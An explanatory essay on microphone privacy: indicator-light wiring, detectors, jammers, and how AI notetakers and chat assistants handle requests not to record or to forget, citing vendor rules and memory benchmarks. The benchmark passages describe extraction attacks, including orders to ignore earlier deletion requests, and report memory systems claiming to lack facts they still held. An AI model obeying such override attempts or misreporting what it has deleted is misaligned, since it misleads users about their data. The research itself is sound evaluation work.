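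A camera's indicator light can be wired into the hardware and still stay off while the camera is filming. In 2014, the computer scientists Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway showed that software alone could cause this in some older MacBooks. Apple had connected the light to a standby signal instead of leaving it to the operating system. The signal both put the camera's sensor to sleep and turned off the light. Brocker and Checkoway rewrote the camera's firmware so that the sensor ignored the signal and kept filming while the light stayed off. This attack would have failed if Apple had connected the light to the sensor's power supply.

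Candid Mic doesn't fully pass the same test. Its indicator, a patch that changes from magenta to green, runs on two photodiodes, while the microphone runs on five others. Closing the lid cuts off both groups, so the patch reliably shows whether the lid is open. But the patch would still turn green if the microphone's circuit had failed, and it could stay magenta while the microphone was working if something shaded only the patch's two photodiodes. One participant's worry that the indicator might be on a different circuit from the microphone was therefore justified.

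Even if a light is properly wired to come on only during recording, a failed bulb makes the device look off while it is recording. A light that comes on when the microphone has no power would fail more safely, because a broken one would make people think the device was listening. The designer would have to make sure that the light can't come on while the microphone still has power.

Software indicators are still useful for detecting some eavesdroppers. An iPhone shows an orange dot when an app is using the microphone. The dot is part of Apple's operating system, so another company's app can't easily turn it off. That makes it fairly good evidence of whether such an app is listening. It is much weaker evidence of whether Apple, or a hacker who controls the whole phone, is listening.

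An accurate indicator light helps only if people believe it. In 2010, a school district near Philadelphia paid a settlement after reports that its staff had spied on students through the cameras in school laptops. Some students had noticed the green camera lights flickering when they weren't using the cameras, and school officials reportedly blamed a technical fault.

A light wired to the power supply can protect a device's owner from a distant hacker, but it gives other people much less assurance about the owner. Meta's smart glasses, for example, have a small white light on the frame that shows when the wearer is taking a photo or video, and the glasses are not supposed to record if the wearer covers it. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling the light on customers' Ray-Ban Meta glasses for about $60 while leaving the camera working. Better wiring would make this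 harder but wouldn't prevent it, since someone with physical access to the glasses can replace the light with another component that draws the same current.

### Detecting a live microphone from outside

A separate instrument might show whether a microphone is on when the device's own light can't. A digital microphone needs a clock signal, a rapid electrical pulse that times its measurements of the sound. In many laptops, this signal travels along a cable to the microphone only while the microphone is on, and the cable gives off faint radio waves at the same frequency. TickTock, a prototype that researchers at the National University of Singapore and Yonsei University presented in 2022, detects those waves. The user holds a probe against the laptop near the cable, and a small computer filters out other signals and checks whether the clock is running.

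The TickTock detector correctly identified whether the microphone was on in 27 of 30 laptops. The three failures were all Apple MacBooks, probably because their metal cases and short cables let less of the signal escape. TickTock worked on only 21 of 40 other devices, which included phones, tablets and smart speakers. If a detector like this finds no signal, that is therefore only weak evidence that the microphone is off, unless somebody has shown that the detector works on that model.

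TickTock can detect that a microphone is on, but not whether software is recording the sound or discarding it, so a smart speaker waiting for its wake word would test positive all day. Its best use on a speaker is to test the mute button. If the clock signal disappears when the owner mutes the speaker and returns when they unmute it, the owner knows, without relying on the maker's description, that the button at least affects the microphone itself. A software mute that only discards the signal would leave the clock running.

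Later work has extended the idea to hidden recorders. In 2023, a Chinese group detected them through the radio waves from the component that turns sound into digital data. The method worked only from about 20 centimetres away, so someone would have to know roughly where to look.

The same emissions can also help an eavesdropper. In 2025, researchers in Florida and Tokyo showed that some digital microphones leak sound by radio, and they recovered recognisable speech from up to two metres away, even through a concrete wall. This strengthens the case for cutting power to the microphone, because a software mute may stop the device from using the sound, but a microphone that is still running may still broadcast it.

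### Other sensors in the room

A device may still be able to pick up speech after all its microphones are disconnected, because sound makes objects vibrate and many sensors detect vibration. In 2014, researchers at Stanford University and the Israeli company Rafael used a phone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, to recognise spoken digits played through a loudspeaker on the same table. Their system identified the right digit about 65% of the time when it had been trained on the same person's voice, and 26% of the time when it hadn't. Guessing would have been right about 9% of the time. In 2020, another group recovered spoken digits with a robot vacuum cleaner's navigation laser, by measuring how sound shook a nearby object such as a rubbish bin.

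These experiments show that a device without a microphone can still pick up some speech. They used short lists of words under conditions set up for the test, so they don't show that a vacuum cleaner can follow a conversation at home. Cheap sensors also tend to be bundled together. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* mentions one board for smart buildings that combines nine sensors, including ones for vibration, motion, air pressure and sound.

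A loudspeaker can also work as a microphone, because its coil moves when a current passes through it and produces a current when sound moves it. In 2016, Israeli researchers wrote malware that recorded people through headphones by making a computer's audio chip treat the headphone socket as an input. This doesn't work with loudspeakers that have their own amplifier, since the amplifier passes signals in only one direction. A smart speaker without a microphone therefore probably couldn't pick up sound through its loudspeaker, provided the maker builds it this way and doesn't later change the design.

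Purism's Librem 5 phone has one physical switch for its microphone and camera, another for its mobile connection and a third for its Wi-Fi. When the owner turns off all three, the phone also cuts power to its motion and light sensors. The phone is of little use in that state, which suggests how much a person may have to switch off to stop a phone from listening.

Most rooms also contain more than one device. Someone who unplugs the kitchen speaker may talk more freely there while a phone on the table and a guest's watch, which the guest controls, continue to listen. Some people respond by carrying jammers. A spoken request has an advantage here because one sentence could silence every assistant in the room if they all obeyed it, whereas a person relying on switches has to find each device and get its owner to agree.

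### Losing hands-free help

Most people buy a smart speaker to use it from across the room with their hands full. Do and colleagues acknowledge that Candid Mic can't be used this way, and participants in the PowerCut study complained that checking a control before every command defeated the purpose of owning a speaker. The loss is much greater for people who depend on voice control, because some of them couldn't open the lid.

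A disconnected microphone can't pick up sounds of an emergency either. Some speakers, including Apple's HomePod, can detect a smoke alarm and alert the owner's phone. A person who falls in the bathroom may be able to shout but not to reach a switch to reconnect the microphone. An alarm button worn around the neck needs no microphone and can replace some of these functions for people willing to wear it, but someone who is unconscious when the smoke alarm goes off can't press it.

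De Vaere and Perrig (2023), in *Hey Kimya, Is My Smart Speaker Spying on Me?*, try to avoid this trade-off. Their system, Kimya, leaves the microphone on but isolates the software that handles its data and clears that software's memory. Because Kimya needs no hardware changes, it is far easier to add to existing products than a new microphone. But the user must again trust something they can't see. They would need a way to check that the isolated software is the version they were promised and that it doesn't send anything out before its memory is cleared.

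A reasonable compromise is to vary the default by room and person. A bedroom speaker's microphone could have no power until someone holds down a button. The same model in the home of a person who has had several falls could listen all the time, with a visible switch that a visiting friend or nurse could ask to have turned off. The maker would have to include the switch in both cases, because an owner can't add one without taking the sealed speaker apart.

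Cutting the power also doesn't erase what the device has already captured. Researchers have designed electronics that users can destroy on purpose, which would let them see that the stored data was gone. But destroying a device doesn't delete copies held elsewhere. A woman who unplugs her speaker just after mentioning a diagnosis still has to ask the software to forget what she said, and rely on it to obey.

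## Whose request counts

Much of the listening that people object to happens on somebody else's device, which they can't unplug as they could their own speaker. The barista whose chats were summarised by a reporter's Apple Watch, for example, couldn't turn the watch off. The four positions are easiest to state when the device's owner wants it to stop listening, and harder to apply when the owner wants a record but another person in the conversation doesn't.

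### A supplier on a video call

Suppose a furniture company tells its buyers to use an AI notetaker on every call with a supplier. Marta, a buyer, starts it before a video call with Owen, who runs a small workshop. After 20 minutes she asks why his last order was late. It was late because his foreman has cancer, so Owen says, "I'd rather you didn't record this bit."

The company and Marta are both principals. Owen is a bystander, even though he is doing half the talking.

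People who think an AI should always obey must decide whether it should obey Owen, who isn't one of its principals. If it has to obey only principals, the notetaker keeps taking notes until Marta stops it. But the reasons for obeying an owner also apply to Owen, since he will hold back if he thinks the notetaker might ignore him. So the notetaker should stop, and Marta can write down that the order was late because of staff illness.

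People who want exceptions for serious harm would also stop the notetaker, since a gap in the company's notes isn't serious harm. If Owen had threatened Marta just before he asked, they might let it keep what it had already transcribed.

Defenders of oversight would want the log to show that the notetaker paused at 10:20 at a guest's request and resumed at 10:26. The company could then tell that the gap wasn't caused by a fault or by Marta hiding something, and the log would contain nothing about the foreman.

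Removing the ability to listen is difficult here, because a call needs both microphones. Owen could mute himself, but then he couldn't answer the question. The nearest equivalent is a notetaker separate from the call, so that Marta can shut it down and Owen can see it leave. In a meeting room, it could be a recorder on the table with a switch anyone can reach.

The strongest objection to giving Owen this power is that he could misuse it. He might ask for a pause, promise a lower price, and later deny the promise. But Marta would know that he had asked for the pause, and a guest's right to stop the recording doesn't oblige anyone to keep talking to him. She could refuse to discuss prices off the record or end the call.

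The objection is more convincing in a large group. If one of 300 people at a lecture could stop every recording, the other 299 would lose a lot. Leaving that person's own questions out of the recording would be fairer. A deaf student may also need live captions, which can continue as long as they aren't saved.

Owen may not feel able to object, because he needs the company's orders. Blanche (2026) says in *Should your AI notetaker be in the room?* that everyone in a meeting should know about the recording, understand what will happen to their data, and be confident that they can opt out. She opens her own meetings by naming the companies that will process the conversation and offering to take notes by hand instead. This makes it much easier to say no than a notice that recording has begun. Early notetakers often joined calls as visible attendees, but Blanche warns that many newer ones are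 invisible to the other people on the call, so Owen can't object to one unless Marta tells him about it.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI rank instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. Owen has no place in either company's ranking.

Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude takes instructions from three types of principal, in roughly descending order of trust: Anthropic itself, *operators*, who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should consider the interests of other people in a conversation but need not follow their instructions. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude translates for someone, and the other person in the conversation is not a principal. Owen is in that person's position. His request alone doesn't oblige a notetaker built on Claude to stop, but Claude should still be honest and considerate towards him, so the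 notetaker shouldn't tell him it has stopped when it hasn't.

Marta can turn his request into a user's instruction by repeating it. If the company has said nothing about pauses, Claude should probably do as she asks. If the company, acting as the operator, has told Claude to record every call in full, the two instructions conflict. Anthropic tells Claude to lean towards the operator in such conflicts unless, for example, that would mean actively harming users or causing significant harm to third parties. Claude would have to judge whether storing the foreman's diagnosis is harmful enough to count as an exception.

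Another of Anthropic's defaults, which operators can't override, forbids Claude from helping with clearly illegal actions against users, "including unauthorized data collection or privacy violations". Because the wording refers only to users, it protects Marta but not Owen, who would have to rely on the exception for third parties or on Claude's wider ethical guidance.

Obeying everyone would be a security risk. Owen's words reach the notetaker as part of the material it is transcribing, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in such material as information. Otherwise, a guest could say "email me your last three transcripts" and might get them. But a notetaker could let anyone tell it to stop recording without accepting their other commands, just as any passenger can press the emergency stop on an escalator without controlling the rest of the building.

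Anthropic already has Claude apply less scrutiny to instructions that ask it to be more cautious. If an unverified message claims to come from the operator and asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would do the same for a user. A notetaker could likewise pause without checking who Owen is. Unlike not swearing, though, a pause deprives the company of part of a record it wanted.

Anthropic's guidance on principals doesn't say what Claude should do when a bystander asks that no record be kept. The version of Anthropic's usage policy in force since 12 November 2026 prohibits tracking people without their consent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. This might cover a notetaker that builds a profile of Owen over months of calls, but probably not a single transcript.

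OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how this *chain of command* works. Every instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model follows the one with the higher level. Developers and users can change the defaults, but nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

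If the company built the notetaker itself on an OpenAI model, its instruction to record would therefore normally outrank Marta's request to pause. (If it bought the notetaker, the seller is the developer, and the seller's settings may determine whether anyone can pause it.)

Some of the new text is more helpful to Owen. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A model that followed this value might at least ask Marta whether to pause. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a new section covers using memory proportionately and with respect for privacy and the user's control. But the user may be the person Owen wants to keep the information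 from.

The Spec's examples do protect some people who aren't users. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. Asked to help with a birthday invitation, the model suggests ramen and mini-golf and doesn't mention Leo's sobriety. This is considerate, but it concerns what the model repeats once it has the information. Leo might not want his friend's assistant to store the fact at all, and the example doesn't give him a way to have it removed.

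Even a perfect rule for the model wouldn't guarantee the request. OpenAI points out that the Spec describes only the model, while the product also includes features such as memory and monitoring. A model could agree to ignore Owen's next few sentences while the meeting software kept saving the audio.

### Contextual integrity

A ranking of people determines whose request the notetaker follows. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* starts from the information instead, and holds that it should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone originally shared it. A doctor can properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

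The theory describes a flow with five parameters, which Zhang and colleagues use in their proposal for privacy-aware agents. Here they are for Owen's explanation:

| Parameter | Owen tells Marta | The notetaker saves it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The foreman | The foreman |
| Sender | Owen | The notetaker |
| Recipient | Marta | Anyone at the company who can open the transcript |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
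| Transmission principle | In confidence, to explain a delay | Company policy, for as long as it keeps transcripts |

The table shows why Owen can happily tell Marta something and still object to the notetaker. It also includes the foreman, who isn't on the call and can't make a request, so a rule based only on requests wouldn't cover him.

A recording can go wrong without anyone making a request. *AI assistants are ratting you out for badmouthing your coworkers* (Lake, 2024) describes how the notetaking service Otter.ai recorded a 2024 Zoom meeting between Alex Bilzerian, a researcher and engineer, and a venture-capital firm. After Bilzerian left, the investors kept talking and Otter kept transcribing. It then automatically emailed him the transcript, which he said included hours of private conversation about the firm's "strategic failures and cooked metrics". He told the investors, who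 apologised, and he abandoned the deal.

Here the hosts needed protection from the guest. Everyone may have been happy for Otter to record the meeting, and consent at the start would not have prevented the problem. After Bilzerian left, the investors were talking only to one another, but he was still due to receive the transcript.

Otter told Lake that users have full control over their settings and that it recommends asking for consent. That defence is rather weak, because people who forget a notetaker is running won't think to change its settings. Microsoft told her that its Copilot assistant shares a recording or transcript only with people who were in the meeting or whom the organiser approves. That rule might not have helped either, because Bilzerian had been in the meeting. A safer default would be to send each person only the part they were present for, or to stop recording when an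 outside guest leaves and ask whether to continue.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply when people disagree about the norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that AI agents may work across many contexts at once and help to shape the norms they should follow. Tech Brew's *The always-on-the-record era* reports that recording is already spreading to happy hours and first dates, often without permission. If enough people do this, they could argue that recording has become the norm. Nissenbaum answers that a practice that breaks an established norm needs a justification, and that people should judge it by whether it serves the purposes of the setting. A first date probably serves its purpose less well when both people speak with a recording in mind.

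The theory is therefore more useful for choosing a notetaker's default behavior than for overruling someone who has stated a preference. If Owen says he doesn't want a record of a supplier call, his request is enough to show that saving one would go against what he expects.

Shared AI memories make it especially important to get the recipient right. In Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, a team at Microsoft describes a memory that many people's agents can use. A language model labels each entry public or private, and software then applies a fixed rule for whether user *u* can read memory *m*:

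V(u, m) = (m is public) or (m is private and u owns m)

The owner is the user whose message created the entry, and only that user can change or delete it. The rule doesn't mention the person the entry is about. If Marta's agent saved a note about the foreman, neither he nor Owen could read or remove it. The label might also be wrong for their purposes, because the model is instructed to treat team meetings as a sign that something is public, but health data as private.

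Johnson and colleagues tested AIM on 672 invented interactions with 93 users, which GPT-4o wrote and people checked. AIM labelled 96% of entries correctly, but on a strict measure it carried out the right memory operation only 58.8% of the time. The 96% measures how often AIM agreed with the test's answers. We can't tell from it whether the people mentioned in the entries would have agreed, because the test didn't include their views.

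### Agents that learn what people want

Marta may not want to deal with a privacy question on every call. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed an agent that learns its user's preferences. Such an agent could act on Marta's preferences without waiting for a command.

They have a sensible reason for it. People tire of privacy settings, agree to things they haven't read, and can't decide in advance about everything an agent might do. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the American system of privacy notices gives people no meaningful way to express or negotiate what they want.

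Zhang and colleagues combine the five parameters into a context, C. The agent then estimates R_user(C, a), the value to the user of action *a* in that context after subtracting the privacy risk. It learns from indirect signs as well as from refusals, for example when a user starts wording questions more vaguely after the agent has mentioned something personal. It chooses the action with the highest expected value:

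a* = arg max E[R_user(C, a)]

The main weakness is that R_user contains only the user's preferences. Suppose recording Owen's explanation is worth +3 to Marta and −4 to Owen. The agent records, because 3 is more than 0. If it gave both people equal weight, the total would be −1 and it would stop. Owen can appear in C, as the sender, but his objection affects the result only if Marta cares about it. Zhang and colleagues say the model could be extended to include benefits to the community, so their mathematics doesn't rule out counting him.

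But the agent would then need to know what Owen wants. It has years of Marta's choices to learn from, but perhaps only 20 minutes of his. To learn more, it would have to build a profile of him just after he asked it not to record him. Asking him what he wants is quicker and requires much less of his data.

*From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) gives another reason to ask. It says AI systems cannot reliably infer interpersonal boundaries or shifting emotional states by themselves, and it recommends quick confirmation steps for sensitive decisions. In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes an agent that handles routine consent forms on websites and refers unclear or risky ones to its user. That is reasonable for websites, but on a call the agent should consult Owen, rather than its user, about recording him.

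An agent could still use learned preferences to offer people more privacy. If it has noticed that Marta usually pauses the notetaker when somebody mentions an illness, it could offer to pause before Owen has to ask. It shouldn't use her long history of recording suppliers as a reason to ignore his request.

### Ways for a bystander to ask

Owen at least has Marta's attention, but a bystander in a café or on a train may not know whose device is listening, and the device may have no way to accept a request from a stranger. On video calls, some people add "I do not consent to transcribing or recording" to their Zoom display names, as Tech Brew reports. Other attendees can read this, but an AI notetaker won't act on it unless someone has designed it to check display names.

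Calls are the easiest place to get everyone's consent. According to Lake, Microsoft Teams administrators can require every participant to agree explicitly to recording before turning on their microphone or camera or sharing content. Anyone who refuses can't speak, so agreeing is more a condition of taking part than a choice.

In a physical room, a bystander could use one of several signals:

| Signal | What the bystander does | What the device needs | Main drawback |
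|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Says "don't record me" | Speech recognition that accepts strangers | The device has to listen first |
| Gesture | Holds up a palm | A camera facing them | It doesn't work on a device with only a microphone |
| Visible tag | Wears a badge or a coloured hat | A camera facing them | It draws attention to the wearer |
| Radio signal | Carries a phone that broadcasts a preference | A short-range receiver | It can pass through walls |

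Researchers have mostly used cameras to test systems that let bystanders signal their privacy preferences. In 2007, a group at Berkeley demonstrated Respectful Cameras, which covered the faces of people wearing coloured hats or vests in surveillance video. Cardea, from researchers in Hong Kong, let people register their faces and preferences in advance, then change those preferences with a hand gesture. Its overall accuracy was 86%. I-Pic, from 2016, used phones that broadcast their owners' preferences over short-range radio. Cameras running I-Pic edited their pictures to match, and the system used cryptography to avoid revealing people's faces or choices to everyone nearby.

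These results don't transfer easily to sound. A camera can blur one face and leave the rest of the picture intact. But if a notetaker deletes everything Owen says, Marta's reply, "I'm so sorry, I hope the treatment goes well," still reveals most of what he said, so a request about a conversation usually has to cover both sides of it.

A device with a microphone can receive a radio signal before it captures any speech, so it doesn't have to listen to people to learn that they object. A watch could leave its summaries off while anyone nearby was broadcasting an objection, without working out which voice was theirs. But one customer could then switch off every such watch in a café, including one whose wearer depends on it to remember things, and a neighbour's phone could do the same through a wall. Requiring the wearer to confirm would reduce this problem, but it would also give the wearer the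 final say.

None of these signals forces a device to comply. Owners who pay someone to disable the recording light on their smart glasses are unlikely to install software that obeys a stranger's badge. A signal would mostly help with owners who would respect other people's wishes if they knew them, which is probably most owners.

### Jammers

Someone who can't ask a device to stop recording, or doesn't expect it to comply, may try to make the recording useless. Deveillance, a start-up, markets a portable jammer called the Spectre I for this purpose.

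Many jammers rely on ultrasound, which people can't hear. A microphone's output isn't perfectly proportional to the sound that reaches it. For an incoming sound *s*, the output is roughly

output = A·s + B·s²

where B is small. If *s* consists of two tones with frequencies f₁ and f₂, the squared term contains a new tone at f₁ − f₂. A jammer that plays 25 kHz and 26 kHz together is therefore silent to people in the room, but the microphone picks up a tone of 1 kHz, in the middle of the range of speech. By varying the frequencies, the jammer can cover a conversation with noise that exists only in the recording.

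No independent test of the Spectre I appears to be public. The best evidence about this type of jammer comes from an ultrasonic bracelet that University of Chicago researchers built in 2020. Ultrasonic speakers are directional, and their waves can cancel out in places, which leaves blind spots. The researchers arranged the speakers in a ring, and the wearer's ordinary arm movements shifted the blind spots. In their tests, the bracelet jammed over 87% of the words spoken around it in any direction, while existing jammers jammed only 30% when they weren't pointed at the microphone.

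The researchers were comparing their own invention with its rivals, so someone else should repeat the test. Even if the result holds, up to 13% of words get through, and these could include sensitive ones such as "cancer". The test is also six years old, and software has since become better at recovering speech from noise. A manufacturer can also filter out ultrasound before it reaches the part of the microphone circuit that creates the false tone. A useful test of the Spectre I would use current phones and wearables, at several distances and in a pocket, and run the recordings through a good speech recogniser.

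A jammer would not help Owen, because it would also jam his own microphone and end the call. In a shared room, it could also disrupt a stranger's phone call or interfere with a hearing aid, whose wearer may not know why it has stopped working. A bystander who uses a jammer because a device ignored their request makes the decision for everyone within range. They would have less reason to carry a jammer if the device accepted a simple request to stop.

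## Whether present systems do what they are asked

A device can accept a request from anyone in the room and still fail to carry it out. How it fails depends partly on whether the request comes before or after a record is made. When someone says "don't record this" or presses a mute button beforehand, the system complies by never making a record. When someone asks it to forget afterwards, it has to find a record it may already have copied to several places. Most tests of microphones concern requests made beforehand, and most tests of chat assistants concern requests to forget.

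### Wake words and mute buttons

A wake word works as a standing request not to record, because a smart speaker is supposed to record nothing until somebody says it. In 2020, researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played 134 hours of television near popular smart speakers, twice, and counted how often each one activated when nobody on screen had said its wake word. The speakers did so up to 0.95 times an hour, or 1.43 times per 10,000 words. On some speakers, a tenth of these accidental activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch a couple of sentences.

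In the same year, a German group collected more than 1,000 phrases that could wake an assistant by mistake, such as "election" for Alexa and "a city" for Siri. A Chinese group generated 965 such phrases in 2021 and found that retraining a detector on them made it less likely to wake by mistake. Makers therefore know how to reduce the problem, but nobody outside the companies can say how much they have reduced it. No comparable test seems to be public for speakers that run Siri AI or Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant built on language models.

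With Alexa+, a speaker can also record more often without a wake word. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, joining turns on Follow-Up Mode, which lets people make another request without repeating the wake word. A light shows when the speaker is recording, but people who turn away to talk to each other after a request may not see it.

Mute buttons in video-call software have a mixed record too. In 2022, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Loyola University Chicago traced what several of these programs did with the microphone while the user was muted. Muting kept the other people on the call from hearing the user, but some programs still read the microphone continuously and others checked it from time to time. Cisco's Webex also sent statistics about the sound to the company's servers. The statistics contained no speech, but the researchers used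 them to tell six background activities apart, including cooking and typing, with about 82% accuracy. Cisco said it stopped sending the statistics after the researchers reported this. No later test of the main programs appears to be public, so it is unclear whether they still behave this way.

A request made through a setting also lasts only as long as the maker keeps the setting. In March 2025, Amazon withdrew an option on some Echo speakers that processed voice commands on the device and kept the recordings off Amazon's servers.

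### Telling a chatbot not to remember

No public test appears to measure whether chat assistants obey the equivalent request, "don't remember what I'm about to tell you". In principle, this should be easier to obey than a request to forget, because the assistant only has to leave the next part of the conversation out of its memory and has no copies to track down. But it must remember the request itself, and recognise weeks later that a remark about chemotherapy falls under "don't store anything about my health".

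The nearest test, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined whether 18 language models used stored memories where they were irrelevant, as when something about a user's education affects an answer about their health. The median model failed in 53% of these cases, which the researchers had selected because other models did badly on them. None of the imaginary users had asked the model to leave anything out, so the result can't show whether asking would have helped.

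Until someone runs the missing test, starting a temporary chat is safer than typing a request, because the setting doesn't depend on how a model interprets a sentence. The operator may still keep a copy for a while.

### Deletion by voice

People who had turned on an option in the Alexa app used to be able to delete an accidental recording by saying "Alexa, delete everything I said today." Engadget's *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening* reports that this doesn't work on devices running Alexa+. The account holder can still delete recordings in the app, but a visitor who hears the speaker wake up by mistake can no longer delete the recording by voice.

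Amazon itself warns customers, without naming Alexa+, that Alexa doesn't always support spoken deletion requests and may misinterpret them or carry them out wrongly. While a deletion is in progress, the old data may still influence Alexa's answers. Deleting recordings and transcripts also leaves other records, such as what Alexa did in response and the preferences it has stored. If a customer chooses not to save any recordings, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days.

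### The BEMULA benchmark

The evidence on typed requests to forget is far better. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, which store what a user says and look it up in later conversations. It also tested a "full-context" model, which has no separate memory and rereads the whole transcript each time. Each system ran on up to three language models: GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3-32B.

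The BEMULA benchmark consists of long conversations in which 50 invented users make a total of 135 forget requests. Some requests cover a single fact, and others cover several facts, a whole category such as finance, or a period of time. A few concern something the user never stated but the assistant could infer, such as how long she has lived in her home. In the rest, the user asks the assistant to replace an old fact with a new one.

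One invented user, a nurse, asks the assistant to forget that she plans to continue her education in critical care nursing. If the assistant can't name the field afterwards, it may have deleted the fact or never stored it, so a system with a poor memory would appear to be good at forgetting.

Xie and colleagues therefore gave every conversation a control version, identical except that small talk replaces each forget request and the assistant's reply to it. A system gets credit for forgetting only if it can name the nurse's field after the control conversation but not after the real one. The control also catches systems that delete too much, since a system should still recall, in both versions, any fact that nobody asked it to forget.

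| What BEMULA tests | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Her field of study, after the control conversation | "Critical care nursing" |
| Forgetting | The same question, after the forget request | The assistant reports that it doesn't have the information |
| Preservation | Her usual work schedule | Three twelve-hour shifts a week, in both versions |
| Relearning | A master's degree in nurse anaesthesia that she mentions later | The assistant remembers the new plan |
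| Resistance to attack | Five attempts to extract the field, such as a yes-or-no guess or an order to ignore earlier deletion requests | The assistant doesn't reveal it |

A system passes a request only if it correctly answers every question about that request and three questions about facts it should keep. A system called LangMem, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did best, passing two of 135 requests (1.5%). Two other combinations of system and model passed one request each, and the remaining 16 passed none.

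This is a severe standard. Passing takes about 15 correct answers on average, so a system that got each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would still pass only about a fifth of requests. The separate scores are more informative, and they are poor too. For LangMem on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash they were 40.6% for forgetting, 35.7% for resistance to attack, 74.0% for preservation and 89.5% for relearning. Xie and colleagues combine the four into one score:

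Score = √(forgetting × resistance) × √(preservation × relearning)

The first square root measures how well the system erases what it should:

√(0.406 × 0.357) = 0.381

The second measures how usable it remains:

√(0.740 × 0.895) = 0.814

Multiplying them gives 31.0%, the highest score in the study. Because the score is a product, a system that wipes its whole memory scores zero, as does one that forgets nothing. The full-context model on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 28.5%, too close to LangMem's score for the test to distinguish the two.

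Xie and colleagues say that LangMem still leaked the information in roughly two-thirds of attacks, but their scoring doesn't quite support that. An attack counts as resisted only if it succeeded on the control conversation. The 64.3% of attacks not counted as resisted may therefore include some that extracted nothing from either version of the conversation.

BEMULA does not test requests made before the information is shared, although one of its users makes one. She writes, "Don't store any of my financial information. Delete everything you have in that category." The benchmark treats this only as a request to delete. In the relearning test, she then mentions another financial fact, and the system earns credit for storing it, so a system that obeyed her first sentence would lose marks. With a small change, the benchmark could test such requests by putting the request before the facts and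 rewarding the system for not having them later.

### Forgetting nothing, or too much

Most of the memory systems failed because the request never changed what they had stored. These are the results on GPT-5.6-Luna:

| System | What it can do with a forget request | Forgetting | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Store it like any other message | 14.7% | 67.3% |
| Mem0 | Delete a fact, if its own update step decides to | 8.5% | 80.0% |
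| LightMem | Nothing during the conversation, since it edits its memory offline | 17.9% | 88.0% |
| SimpleMem | Little, since it summarises each stretch of conversation once and never edits the summary | 16.1% | 82.7% |
| A-MEM | Rewrite a related note, but not delete it | 33.0% | 59.3% |
| LangMem | Delete the notes it happens to retrieve | 37.9% | 20.0% |
| Full context | Follow the instruction not to mention the fact | 26.8% | 73.3% |

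Mem0 usually repeated the supposedly forgotten fact word for word. LangMem is the only one that can remove notes directly in response to the conversation, but that function is off by default, so Xie and colleagues had to turn it on.

LangMem's low preservation score shows the opposite failure. On GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem lost facts that no request had mentioned, including a user's street address. It also remembered only about half of the target facts in the control conversations, which limited its maximum forgetting score. LangMem did far better on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so a product's ability to forget may change when its maker switches language models.

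The full-context model on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash couldn't delete anything, but in 66 of its 81 preservation failures it answered "I don't have that information" about facts that were still in its transcript. To the user, this looks the same as deletion until somebody tries to get the fact back. On GPT-5.6-Luna, the full-context model was weakest against orders to ignore earlier deletion requests, and was credited with resisting only 9.7% of them. Mem0 had mostly kept the facts, and an indirect question was enough to retrieve them.

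Replacing a fact worked better than deleting one. On the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually remained in storage, and no system scored above 30.5% at resisting attempts to extract it. This is a problem for someone who has moved to get away from an ex-husband, though not for someone whose taste in food has changed.

Forgetting was also harder in longer conversations. LangMem's forgetting score on GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 66.7% in the shortest fifth of the conversations to 21.9% in the longest fifth. Even the longest conversations cover only a few months, and people may use the same assistant for years.

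GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the models under test, generated the artificial conversations in BEMULA. Another, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, graded the answers, though a human checker agreed with it on 98 of 100 answers. More importantly, the models tested are components that developers use to build assistants, and the tests didn't involve using a delete button, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude would fail.

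### Five commercial assistants

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika through their ordinary websites. They created two imaginary people, each with 83 personal details such as an illness, an income or an immigration status, and chose unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026, they revealed these details to the assistants through free accounts. On some accounts, they did so in ordinary conversations about tasks such as writing an email. On others, they pasted in text that contained the details and phrases such as "remember this", then asked the assistant to summarise or rewrite it.

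The researchers next deleted the chat history but left the assistants' saved memories in place. They looked at the page where users can review those memories, asked each assistant in general what it remembered, and then asked about the details one by one. After the ordinary conversations, they found this many of the 83 details:

| Assistant | On the memory page | By asking about each detail | By any of the three methods |
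|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 29 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 40 | 49 |

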